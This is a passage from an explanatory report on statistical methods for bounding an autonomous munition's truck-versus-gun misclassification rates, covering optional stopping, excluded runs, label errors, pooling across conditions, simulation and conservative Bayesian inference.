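The formulas also assume that testers fixed the number of trials in advance, ran them once, counted all of them and knew the right answers. Suppose testers plan for 59 trucks, but extend the trial to 93 after one error and to 124 after a second. Each number is correct by itself, but software with a true error rate of 5 percent would pass at one of the three points 9.3 percent of the time, nearly double the intended risk. The risk grows with more looks at the data. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good robot control programs, checking the results after every 100 runs up to 1,200. An ordinary statistical test wrongly showed the new program to be better 16.1 percent of the time, about three times the nominal rate.

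Testers can legitimately stop early if the test's rules allow for it from the start. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that fixes the maximum number of trials and the permitted risk beforehand, then specifies which counts justify stopping at each step. It needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. The test compares two programs, but the same approach works for comparing one munition with a fixed limit.

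To check whether the testers decided when to stop during the trial, a reader can compare the number of encounters with a test plan dated before the first flight. If there is no plan, it is worth asking why the trial stopped at an unusual total such as 137. The outcomes in flight order will also show whether the trial ended just as the bound fell below the requirement.

### Testing repeatedly on the same data

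A developer who tries 20 software versions on the same 200 trucks and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, a robot program that had scored highest in repeated tests had a recorded success rate of 63 percent. A replay of the selection process reproduced that figure from a true rate of 56.5 percent. Adjusting the score threshold after seeing the results also reuses the test data. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, whose method sets the threshold after the test, acknowledge that this could make the reliability assessment optimistic.

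The final report usually mentions only the version that scored best, so a reader has to ask how many versions the developer scored on the test set, and when. The best check is a new trial with the software and threshold frozen. If the error rate rises well beyond what chance would explain, the old figure was low partly because the developer had picked the version that scored best on that test set.

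### Dropping runs as invalid

Some runs are invalid, for instance because the camera was never switched on. But testers may look for a fault only after a bad result, or discard a run because of a fault that would also occur in use. A missile defense test in June 1997 shows how hard it is to judge such exclusions afterwards. A sensor made by Boeing observed a mock warhead and decoys in space, and software made by TRW had to pick out the warhead. In August the contractors reported that it had done so. The following April they disclosed that the analysis had used about one-third of the target signals, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review by the auditors of the US Congress.

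Most of the signals they excluded came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. One explanation for excluding the last seconds was that objects were leaving the field of view, but GAO found that several seconds of data were missing from before that happened. Boeing said the images had blurred, which GAO could not confirm for all of the missing data. When TRW later analyzed a few more seconds, the software still ranked the warhead first, but one decoy was rising in the ranking. An independent team checked the work using data the contractors had already processed, so it could neither prove nor disprove the claim.

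The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* notes that GAO found no fraud, and that the contractors' reports, taken together, conveyed the limitations. But GAO objected to undefined words such as "excellent", which Boeing and TRW had used to describe a sensor that ran too warm and often detected targets where there were none.

GAO found the gap by comparing the period analyzed with the full recording. A reader of a munition claim can likewise use flight logs to match every launch to a scored encounter or a written reason for excluding it. If a claim cites 59 encounters without an error and the logs show 6 more that testers discarded, the worst case counts all 6 as errors, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 5 to about 17 percent. If that would change the decision, the reasons for the exclusions need close examination.

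### Mislabeled outcomes

The recorded answer may itself be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, and had five people review each label they checked. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and about 6 percent in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. At 3.3 percent, a trial with 200 trucks would contain six or seven wrong labels, more than twice the 3 errors in the example. These could make correct results look like errors or hide real errors.

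Wrong labels can also make worse software score higher. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models tended to reproduce systematic mistakes in the labels, so on the mislabeled images they scored better than smaller ones against the original labels and worse against the corrected labels. The same effect could raise a munition's score if the people who labeled its training images also labeled the test images and made the same mistake about trucks under tarpaulins in both.

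Labeling mistakes are largely avoidable on a test range, because testers can record which vehicle they parked where instead of asking someone to identify it from the image. For footage from the field, a reader should ask who assigned the labels and whether they could see the software's answer. A second team should relabel a random sample, including encounters scored as correct. Developers naturally recheck the cases where their software seems to have failed, and some of those will turn out to be labeling mistakes. If nobody rechecks the apparent successes, every correction lowers the measured error rate.

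## Combining results across conditions

Even with careful labeling, each cell may have too little data for a tight bound. If the munition meets 480 trucks spread evenly over 40 cells, each cell has 12 encounters, and a cell with no errors in 12 still has a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 22 percent on its false-target rate. The evaluator can accept weak bounds, pay for more flights, or let results from one cell count as evidence about another. Borrowing results is often reasonable, but it can hide a high error rate in the one cell where the munition is dangerous.

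### Forty bounds at once

Suppose the program tests the system on 59 trucks in each of the 40 cells and calculates a separate 95 percent bound for each cell. If the cells are independent and each bound holds exactly 95 percent of the time, the chance that all 40 hold is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. On average two of the bounds are wrong, and the test results don't identify which ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk among the cells. To keep the chance of any wrong bound below 5 percent, each of the 40 cells is allowed a risk of 0.125 percent. Excluding a 5 percent error rate then takes 131 trucks per cell without an error instead of 59, and the program needs 5,240 trucks instead of 2,360. The correction also works when the cells are not independent, because the chance that at least one bound fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. When the cells are independent,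 an exact calculation would require only one fewer truck per cell.

Whether a claim needs the correction depends on how people will use it. A commander who plans to fly only over snow in daylight, and chose that cell before seeing any results, can use its ordinary 95 percent bound. A developer who tests 40 cells and then puts those that pass into the tested envelope needs joint coverage across all 40. If 20 of the cells have a true error rate of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of them gets through 59 truck encounters without an error and enters the envelope is about 63 percent. With 131 truck encounters per cell, it is about 2 percent.

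An evaluator who accepts the munition only if all 40 cells pass does not need the correction, because a munition with a bad cell is accepted only if that cell passes. But this rule often rejects good weapons. Software with a 1 percent error rate in every cell has a 55 percent chance of passing any one cell and practically no chance of passing all 40. A plan that uses this rule therefore has to allow a few errors in each cell, which requires more encounters.

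### Regression on the factors

Regression assumes that each factor's effect carries over from one cell to another. In this invented trial, testers have plenty of data for three cells and very little for the fourth.

| Trucks declared guns | Shallow angle | Steep angle |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 of 400 | 8 of 400 |
| Snow | 12 of 400 | 0 of 12 |

Logistic regression, the usual choice for outcomes that are either right or wrong, works with the odds of an error:

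ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × (snow) + c × (steep)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. At a shallow angle, snow roughly triples the odds. In clear weather, a steep angle roughly doubles them. If both effects carry over, snow and a steep angle together multiply the odds by about six, which gives an error rate of 5.9 percent in the fourth cell. Fitting the model to all four cells, including the 12 clean encounters, lowers the estimate to 4.6 percent, with an approximate upper 95 percent bound of 12 percent. The cell's own data gave a bound of 22 percent.

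The improvement depends on the assumption that snow and a steep angle together do not raise the error rate more than their separate effects would predict. This assumption could fail if, for instance, snow on a truck's roof hides the features that distinguish the truck from a gun when seen from above. If the true error rate in the cell combining snow and a steep angle were 15 percent, 12 encounters without an error would still occur 14 percent of the time, and the regression would then report a bound below the true rate.

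Statisticians can add an interaction term, which gives the combination of snow and a steep angle its own effect. In this small example, the estimate for the fourth cell would then depend only on its own 12 encounters, and the bound would return to 22 percent.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, assessed software that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided 5,000 patients by race, age and gender into 32 groups, almost half of which had fewer than 25 people. To borrow information across groups, they used a regression with shared terms for age, race and gender, a term for each group, and a penalty that shrinks any term the data do not support. The regression's estimates were much closer to the truth than separate calculations for each group,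 especially for small groups.

The confidence intervals improved less, narrowing by at most 20 percent. The estimates are accurate because they are deliberately biased toward the other groups, so Herlihy and colleagues needed a special method to make the intervals wide enough. An evaluator of the munition compares the bound with the requirement, so borrowing helps less than the better estimates suggest.

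In the same study, Herlihy and colleagues compared models with and without particular terms to see which factors mattered. They found no detectable difference between groups in the rate at which the software missed patients who did return. They attributed this to small samples and did not treat it as evidence of equal performance. A developer who reports "no significant interaction" between snow and viewing angle after 12 encounters should be equally cautious.

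### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical Bayesian model makes the looser assumption that the error rates of all the cells come from a common distribution. The well-tested cells show what that distribution looks like, and the model pulls the estimate for each sparse cell toward it.

Suppose false-target rates in the well-tested cells average 3 percent and mostly lie between about 1 and 6 percent. A beta distribution with parameters 3 and 97 describes this spread. Using it as a prior has the same effect as adding 100 encounters, 3 of them errors, to each cell's own count. A full hierarchical model would also allow for uncertainty about the two parameters.

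| Cell's own result | Estimate and upper bound from the cell alone | Estimate and upper bound from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 12 | 0%, 22% | 2.7%, 5.6% |
| 3 errors in 12 | 25%, 53% | 5.4%, 9.2% |

The model works as the tester hoped for the cell without errors. But in the cell where the munition classified three of 12 trucks as guns, the model estimates an error rate of 5.4 percent, even though that cell's own data exclude any rate below 7.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. Pulling the estimate down helps if the three errors were bad luck, but it is dangerous if something in that cell makes the software mistake trucks for guns.

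Methods of this kind are usually judged by their total error, which can hide the same problem. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) compared predictions for seven tools, some with little data. The total squared error was 0.234 with a separate model for each tool, 0.187 with one model for all, and 0.176 with a hierarchical model, a compromise between the two. But the single shared model did slightly better than the hierarchical one for at least two of the tools. A commander flying in snow depends on the accuracy of one cell, which total error doesn't measure.

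### Finding a bad cell behind a model

The simplest check is to print each cell's raw count beside its modeled rate, so that readers can see a discrepancy such as "3 of 12" next to "5.4 percent." Testers can also calculate how often such a result would occur if the model were correct. Under the beta distribution above, a cell with 12 encounters would have 3 or more errors less than 1 percent of the time. Among 40 cells of this size, however, at least one would do so about 30 percent of the time. The result is therefore a reason to test the munition against more trucks in that condition, but it doesn't prove that the cell's error rate is unusually high.

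Another check is to refit the model without a cell and see whether the other cells predict its result. This works well for cells with plenty of data. In the regression example, the other three cells predict an error rate of 5.9 percent for the fourth. Its 12 error-free encounters fit that rate well, but they are also compatible with 15 percent. Only new flights can distinguish these rates. In 59 more encounters, a true rate of 15 percent would produce about 9 errors, and the predicted rate about 3.

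Adding all the test results together can hide bad cells even before any modeling. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an object detector on a large collection of driving images. It found 65 percent of 24,650 people overall, and also 65 percent of those in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22. If those 22 people were independent encounters, the detection rate in that cell is below 42 percent at 95 percent confidence, though Herd and colleagues treat the cell mainly as needing more data. People photographed in the same street are not independent, so the true bound may be weaker.

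CUBICS also tested the effect of recording the wrong conditions. Moving clear-day results into the foggy cell made detection in fog look better, and even a few mistakes had a visible effect because the cell had so little data of its own. If 1 percent of the 4,242 people seen in clear daylight had gone into the foggy cell by mistake, its detection rate would have risen from 23 to about 51 percent. For cells with little data, testers should check the recorded weather and angle as carefully as the vehicle labels.

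### The overall figure as a weighted sum

Once each cell has an error rate, the overall rate in use is

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where p is a cell's error rate and w is its share of encounters in the operating profile. For a false-target rate, the shares must be shares of the trucks that the munition meets, and for a miss rate, shares of the guns. The two can differ a great deal if gun crews wait for snow before moving.

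This example has three cells. The joint bounds use the Bonferroni correction, so all three hold simultaneously with at least 95 percent confidence.

| Weather | Errors | Estimate | Bound for one cell | Joint bound | Share of trucks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Rain | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 20% |
| Snow | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 30% |

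The weighted estimate is 1.55 percent. Applying the same weights to the joint bounds gives an upper bound of about 4 percent, which is cautious because all three cells are unlikely to be at their worst at once. A common approximation adds the variances instead:

upper bound = estimate + 1.645 × √[Σ w² p(1 − p) / n]

This approximation gives 2.3 percent. It is less reliable when there are few errors, and a cell with no errors adds nothing to the sum, as if testers knew its error rate was zero. The cautious version is better for approval decisions, and the approximation is better for tracking progress.

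These bounds assume the operating profile is known, but it is a forecast. If the forecasters can say only that between 20 and 60 percent of trucks will appear in snow, with rain fixed at 20 percent, the evaluator should use the worst profile in that range. With 60 percent of trucks in snow, the cautious bound rises from 4 to about 5.5 percent. If nobody can forecast the weather, the only safe overall bound is the highest joint bound, 6.7 percent.

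If a developer has kept only the overall error rate from the test, an evaluator who knows the mix of conditions in the test and in use can still set a limit on the overall rate in use. That rate cannot exceed the test rate multiplied by the largest ratio between a cell's share in use and its share in the test. For the munition whose encounters were 10 percent snow in the test and 70 percent at the front, the ratio is 7. Its error rate in the test was 7.2 percent, so the limit at the front is about 50 percent, compared with an actual rate of 32.4 percent.

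Engineers who assess protection systems, such as emergency shutdown systems in plants, have the same problem. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a way to estimate the bound when the test profile differs from the profile in use. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) uses two stages of Bayesian inference and covers profiles that keep changing. This is closer to war, where the enemy has some control over the profile.

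Reweighting also needs detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* found that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For the munition, each entry should show the cell, the true object and what the software declared. If an entry shows only "error", assessors cannot tell whether to weight it as an error on a truck or on a gun.

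CUBICS criticizes pooled figures more strongly. For people, its weighted detection rate and the pooled rate were both 65.3 percent, but the weighted rate had about 21 times the uncertainty on the scale that Herd and colleagues use. Much of that difference probably comes from the number of situations, because their method assumes almost nothing about each one at the start and then averages the uncertainty. If the conditions in use match those in the data, ordinary statistics give the two rates margins of error of about the same width.

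### The average, the worst cell or the whole table

The weighted average predicts the total number of errors over a campaign, but it can improve while the worst cell gets worse, if that cell is rare enough.

Reporting the worst cell protects against that, and the figure holds for any mix of the tested cells. But the cell with the highest bound may only be the one with the least data. In the examples above, a cell with no errors in 12 encounters has a bound of 22 percent, while one with 6 errors in 200 has a bound of 5.8 percent. A developer who sees only the 22 percent figure cannot tell whether to fix the software or run more test encounters. If the worst cell is instead defined as the one with the highest observed error rate, the selection will often be due to chance.

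The claim should therefore be the full table, with counts and bounds, because readers can use it to calculate an average for the profile they expect but can't recover the table from an average. If a contract sets its requirement by the worst cell, the requirement should apply to the highest joint bound, and each cell should have a minimum number of encounters so that a lack of data doesn't decide the outcome.

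### From cells to a moving system

As a munition approaches a vehicle, its chance of detecting the vehicle changes with distance. Cleaveland and colleagues use the widened intervals described earlier, one for each distance bin, to bound the result of a whole maneuver. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle.

One method divides the permitted risk among the bins, as in the Bonferroni correction. With 42 bins and a joint risk of 5 percent, each interval would need about 99.9 percent confidence. A logistic regression fitted to all the data determines how much to widen each interval. Narrow bins start with wide intervals because they contain less data, while broad bins need more widening. A program called a model checker then combines the intervals with a model of a car's motion and brakes to calculate the highest and lowest chance of a collision that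 they allow.

The realistic test used a driving simulator with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The model was built from 181,000 images that the detector processed during 500 approaches at a constant speed. In 500 subsequent braking trials from 50 meters at 20 meters per second, the car crashed 330 times, or 66 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 62 to 70 percent. The full method's range contained that whole interval for every bin width tested. The range never contained the true chance of a collision when the method used the observed detection rates without intervals, and it did so only for small bins when the method left out the widening.

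They also tried taking the intervals directly from the regression. In an earlier experiment with an artificial detector, this worked almost perfectly, because the detector's true performance followed exactly the kind of curve the regression assumes. With the real detector, the intervals were wrong for small bins. A regression's intervals account for uncertainty about which curve of the assumed shape fits best, but not for the possibility that the shape is wrong. The same objection applies to the 12 percent bound for snow at a steep angle.

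The intervals treat the 181,000 images as independent, although they came from only 500 approaches to one car. The guarantee also assumes that the regression does not underestimate the change inside a bin. Finally, the model treats detections as independent of each other given the distance, but a munition that mistakes a truck for a gun at 300 meters may well make the same mistake at 290. The method still gave correct ranges, which is encouraging, but this was partly because the ranges were very wide for larger bins.

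### Operating profiles and small changes to images

The weighted sum can also use much finer divisions than snow or viewing angle. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the space of possible inputs into tiny regions, which they also call cells, each covering only slight variations of an input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work partly sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence.

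For each region, the method estimates the chance that the next input falls there and the chance that the software misclassifies an input from that region. The second estimate comes from a robustness test, which makes many small random changes to a test image and counts how often the software misclassifies the changed versions. Multiplying the two chances for each region and adding up the products gives the overall error rate, so regions that are more likely to occur in use count for more.

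A toy problem with points on a square had 62,500 regions. The software got 1.8 percent of an ordinary test set wrong, but the method estimated its error rate at 0.489 percent, with an upper 97.5 percent bound of 0.490 percent. That bound does not match the published variance, which would give a bound of about 0.9 percent under Dong and colleagues' formula, unless the column labeled as variance actually holds standard deviations.

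Photographs have too many possible regions to test them all, so the method compresses each image into a few numbers, estimates the operating profile from the compressed images, and tests a random sample of regions. Dong and colleagues applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognize six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign. Training the software to resist small changes lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle. For the robot, the same kind of training cut a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the software less reliable overall.

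They are frank about the assumptions behind these figures, several of which would be hard to defend for the munition:

- The collected data represent the operating profile. Developers often collect equal numbers of each object instead, and the real profile may be unknown.
- Objects of different kinds never look almost identical, so every image in a region has the same correct label. For the underwater vehicle, the team also removed images that showed more than one kind of object. A road with guns and trucks side by side would not qualify.
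- Inputs are spread evenly within each region, and the estimates for different regions are independent. Dong and colleagues say that the independence is hard to justify in practice.
- For photographs, uncertainty about each region's own error rate and share is small enough to ignore.
- The software does better than random guessing in every region.

The last assumption can completely hide a region where the software performs badly. In the toy problem, if a region contained no labeled data, the method treated the label the software gave most often to random samples there as correct. If the software was consistently wrong in such a region, the method scored the software as almost perfect there. This may explain part of the gap between 1.8 and 0.49 percent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest paying people to label more of these regions.

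Small changes to an image also do not reproduce changes in the weather. Slightly altered versions of a photograph of a truck in sunshine do not show the same truck under snow. The method can add detail within a cell that testers have already covered, but it does not replace flights in untested cells.

### When simulated encounters count

Simulation can ease the shortage. A computer can show the munition's software 10,000 trucks in snow overnight, and the identity of every vehicle is known. Developers can also make synthetic images by changing real ones, for example by adding snow to a summer photograph. Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary, but say developers must justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios, and validate it with at least some real trials.

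Realistic pictures are not enough to show that a simulator is faithful, because software can react to details that people do not notice. Testers should fly the camera past real trucks and recreate the same encounters in the simulator, with the same vehicles, angles, distances and weather. They can then compare error rates within each cell and check whether the software fails on the same trucks. If it makes 3 errors in 100 encounters in both the real and simulated tests, but on different trucks, the matching rates may be a coincidence.

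This comparison does not reduce the number of live trials needed in the cells where testers make it. Showing that the real error rate in snow is below 5 percent still takes 59 encounters with real trucks without an error. Testers save trials by trusting the simulator in cells without live trials because it was right in others. That assumption is much like the one behind regression. If the simulator is badly wrong in 4 of 40 cells, a check of 8 cells chosen at random has a 39 percent chance of missing all 4. Testers should therefore add the cells that are hardest to simulate, such as those with fog or partly hidden vehicles, to the random sample, and write down the simulator's predictions before each flight.

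The test images must also come from a different source than the training images. If developers train and test the software on synthetic snow from the same generator, a good score may show only that the software has learned patterns specific to that generator. The braking study has a related limit, because its approaches and crashes all took place in one simulator. The agreement it found supports the mathematics of combining bins, but any claim about a real car would need trials on a real road.

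Results from simulations, even validated ones, belong in a separate column of the table. Suppose the software makes 200 errors in 10,000 simulated encounters and 9 errors in 60 live ones. Combining them gives an error rate of 2.1 percent, which hides the live rate of 15 percent. Simulated errors are useful sooner than simulated successes. If the software fails on a simulated truck under a snow-covered tarpaulin, testers can put a real tarpaulin on a real truck the next time it snows and see whether the software fails there too.

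## Rare errors and repeated use

Munitions with a false-target rate of 1 percent would mistake about 100 trucks for guns if they passed 10,000. Use on that scale requires a much lower rate, which takes more encounters to demonstrate. Under the zero-error rule, testers would need about 300,000 trucks without a mistake to show that the rate is below 0.001 percent. If they flew past 200 different trucks every day, they would need just over four years to cover a single cell.

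### A million years of testing

Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for software on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a computer whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the average wait for a first failure would be more than a million years with one computer on test and 114 years with 10,000. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

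Such a strict requirement can be reasonable when many copies of a system run for years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 averages one critical failure per billion hours, the fleet has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, which is at odds with the simple, conservative designs favored for protection from a system's own faults.

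Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the trend can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet a one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

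The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures.

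They also calculate what a perfect record is worth to someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of a further failure-free period of length t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count encounters instead of hours, a munition that has encountered 1,000 trucks without a mistake has about a 91 percent chance of making none in the next 100 encounters, but only a 50 percent chance of making none in the next 1,000. A perfect record is therefore good evidence only about a period much shorter than the one it covers.

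The argument is strongest for systems that process many inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, even a one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 16 days to test. The munition is more like this slow system than a flight computer, since it may meet ten trucks in a flight and a simulator can test its software on 10,000 overnight. The obstacle is then the simulator's fidelity rather than computing time, because to support a rate of 0.001 percent it would have to reproduce errors too rare to check in any affordable live trial.

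### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. The zero-error rule gives this figure when each mile is a trial, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

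Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has now covered almost that distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference far too large to be chance.

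Frequent events take much less driving to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, those rates correspond to about 64 and 203 crashes, which is a clear difference.

At the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a Waymo record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of their standard. That record would also combine many versions of the software, and Waymo's roads don't represent all American roads.

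A system with a good overall record can still perform badly in particular conditions. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

Weapons rarely gather this much experience. A robotaxi drives all day in peacetime, and a crash usually leaves a damaged car and witnesses. The munition flies once, for an hour or two, and destroys itself. If it strikes a truck behind enemy lines, the side that launched it may never learn what it hit. A long war involves many launches, but the enemy changes its camouflage and developers change the software, so earlier results may no longer apply.

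An unarmed munition circling over a highway at home could easily observe thousands of civilian trucks a day. Because there would be no self-propelled guns on the road, every declaration of a gun would be an error, so nobody would have to label the trucks. This could give a very tight bound on the false-target rate for ordinary trucks on ordinary roads. The test would not measure the miss rate, and the bound would not cover trucks driving past smoke and wreckage.

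### Conservative Bayesian inference

When testing can't supply enough evidence, an assessor can also use other evidence, such as experience with similar systems or an inspection of the design. Bayesian methods include this evidence in the prior. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and nobody's evidence is that detailed. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds beliefs they cannot justify. After a test with few or no errors, those extra beliefs can determine the result.

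In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than the design goal." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method reports the lowest confidence in the final claim that any of them gives. Anyone who accepts the stated beliefs and the statistical model should be at least that confident, whatever else they believe.

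Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The claim is that the car's death rate per mile is no higher than p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The design goal, ε, is one hundredth of p. Before any road test, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets the goal. If the car then drives n miles without a death, the calculation is as follows.

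1. Put the probability θ exactly at the goal. This is the worst place for it, because an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record.
2. Put the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above the human rate. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose.
3. Use Bayes' rule to compare the two possibilities after n miles without a death:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

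4. Set the confidence to 95 percent and solve for n, which gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747, and dividing it by 1.079 per 100 million miles gives 69 million miles. For θ = 0.1, the result is 476 million miles. The table also gives results for two other priors and for the munition, where the claim is a false-target rate of at most 1 percent and the design goal is 0.1 percent.

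| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death | Trucks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 569 |
| 50% | 273 million | 326 |
| 90% | 69 million | 83 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary zero-error rule gives 275 million miles and 299 trucks, about as much testing as a prior confidence of 50 percent requires.

With these beliefs, no amount of testing can support a claim better than the design goal, because the assessor has given no reason to think that the system surpasses it. A single error also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the assessor of the munition starts with 90 percent confidence and adds only that the false-target rate can't be below one in a million. One error then raises the number of trucks needed from 83 to 992. Software that makes one error in a million encounters would almost never have made one so soon, so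 under the worst-case prior the error is strong evidence that the software is bad. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues found that the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 percent below the human rate, compared with about 5 billion for Kalra and Paddock's method.

### When the log says only "error"

Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 paper *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* extends the method to software that can err in two ways. Their example is a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. It can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or let a danger through (a false negative). Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows the type of each past error with one who knows only the total number.

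Both assessors need the same number of successes while the log contains no errors, but their requirements differ after the first error. Suppose both have ruled out only that the false positive and false negative rates sum to zero. A good monitor could still have a false positive rate of zero, with all its rare errors being false negatives. Such a monitor could not have produced a log that contains a false positive. In the worst case, one false positive therefore reduces confidence in the claim to zero, and no finite number of further successes restores it.

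The assessor whose log records only "one error" doesn't face this contradiction and calculates that a finite run of successes is enough, so the less detailed log leads to a more optimistic conclusion.

The result shows that the assessor's stated beliefs failed to exclude a monitor that is incapable of false positives. Nobody has to believe that the monitor is like this. An assessor with evidence that each kind of error has at least a tiny probability avoids the collapse, although in one of the paper's examples the number of further successes needed is still about a thousand times the number calculated from a log that doesn't record error types. For the munition, the assessor should therefore state a minimum miss rate and a minimum false-target rate before the trial. If an old log doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can stay cautious by calculating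 the confidence for every possible split of the errors and using the lowest.

### Does the prior carry the claim?

The main objection to this approach is that an assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence needs no test at all, as the last row of the table shows. Raising the prior from 10 to 90 percent saves about 400 million miles of driving, so a developer under pressure will find reasons for the higher number. Littlewood and Strigini give a starker example, in which the required median time to failure is a million hours but testers can run the system for only a thousand. The assessor can then conclude that the system meets the requirement only by essentially believing it before the test.

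Defenders of conservative Bayesian inference can reply that an official who approves a munition based on a 95 percent confidence bound still relies on some prior belief about how good it is, even if that belief is unstated. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the belief to be stated, so others can challenge it. It also avoids the hidden beliefs that come with a prior distribution chosen for mathematical convenience.

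That answers the charge of concealment, but the number still needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and concede that justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars remains an unsolved problem. The munition has the same problem. Engineers may be able to verify a device that blocks attacks outside a permitted area, but it can't tell a truck from a gun.

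A developer's past success is also weak support. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a developer who met the goal in all n earlier projects will meet it in the next. If the assessor starts with no other knowledge, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight successful projects, all similar to the new one, and few makers of autonomous weapons can have such a record.

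The dispute over the prior matters less when the requirement is modest. For a false-target rate of 1 percent, a skeptic with a prior of 10 percent asks for 569 trucks and an optimist with a prior of 90 percent asks for 83. A program that can test 569 trucks should do so, because that number satisfies both. For a rate of 0.001 percent, with a goal ten times lower, the same skeptic would ask for about 570,000 trucks, and the prior would unavoidably determine the result.

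### From one encounter to a campaign

Even a low error rate adds up. If the chance of an error in one encounter is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one error in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 encounters have a 63 percent chance of at least one error.

| Error rate per encounter | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters | 10,000 encounters |
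|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
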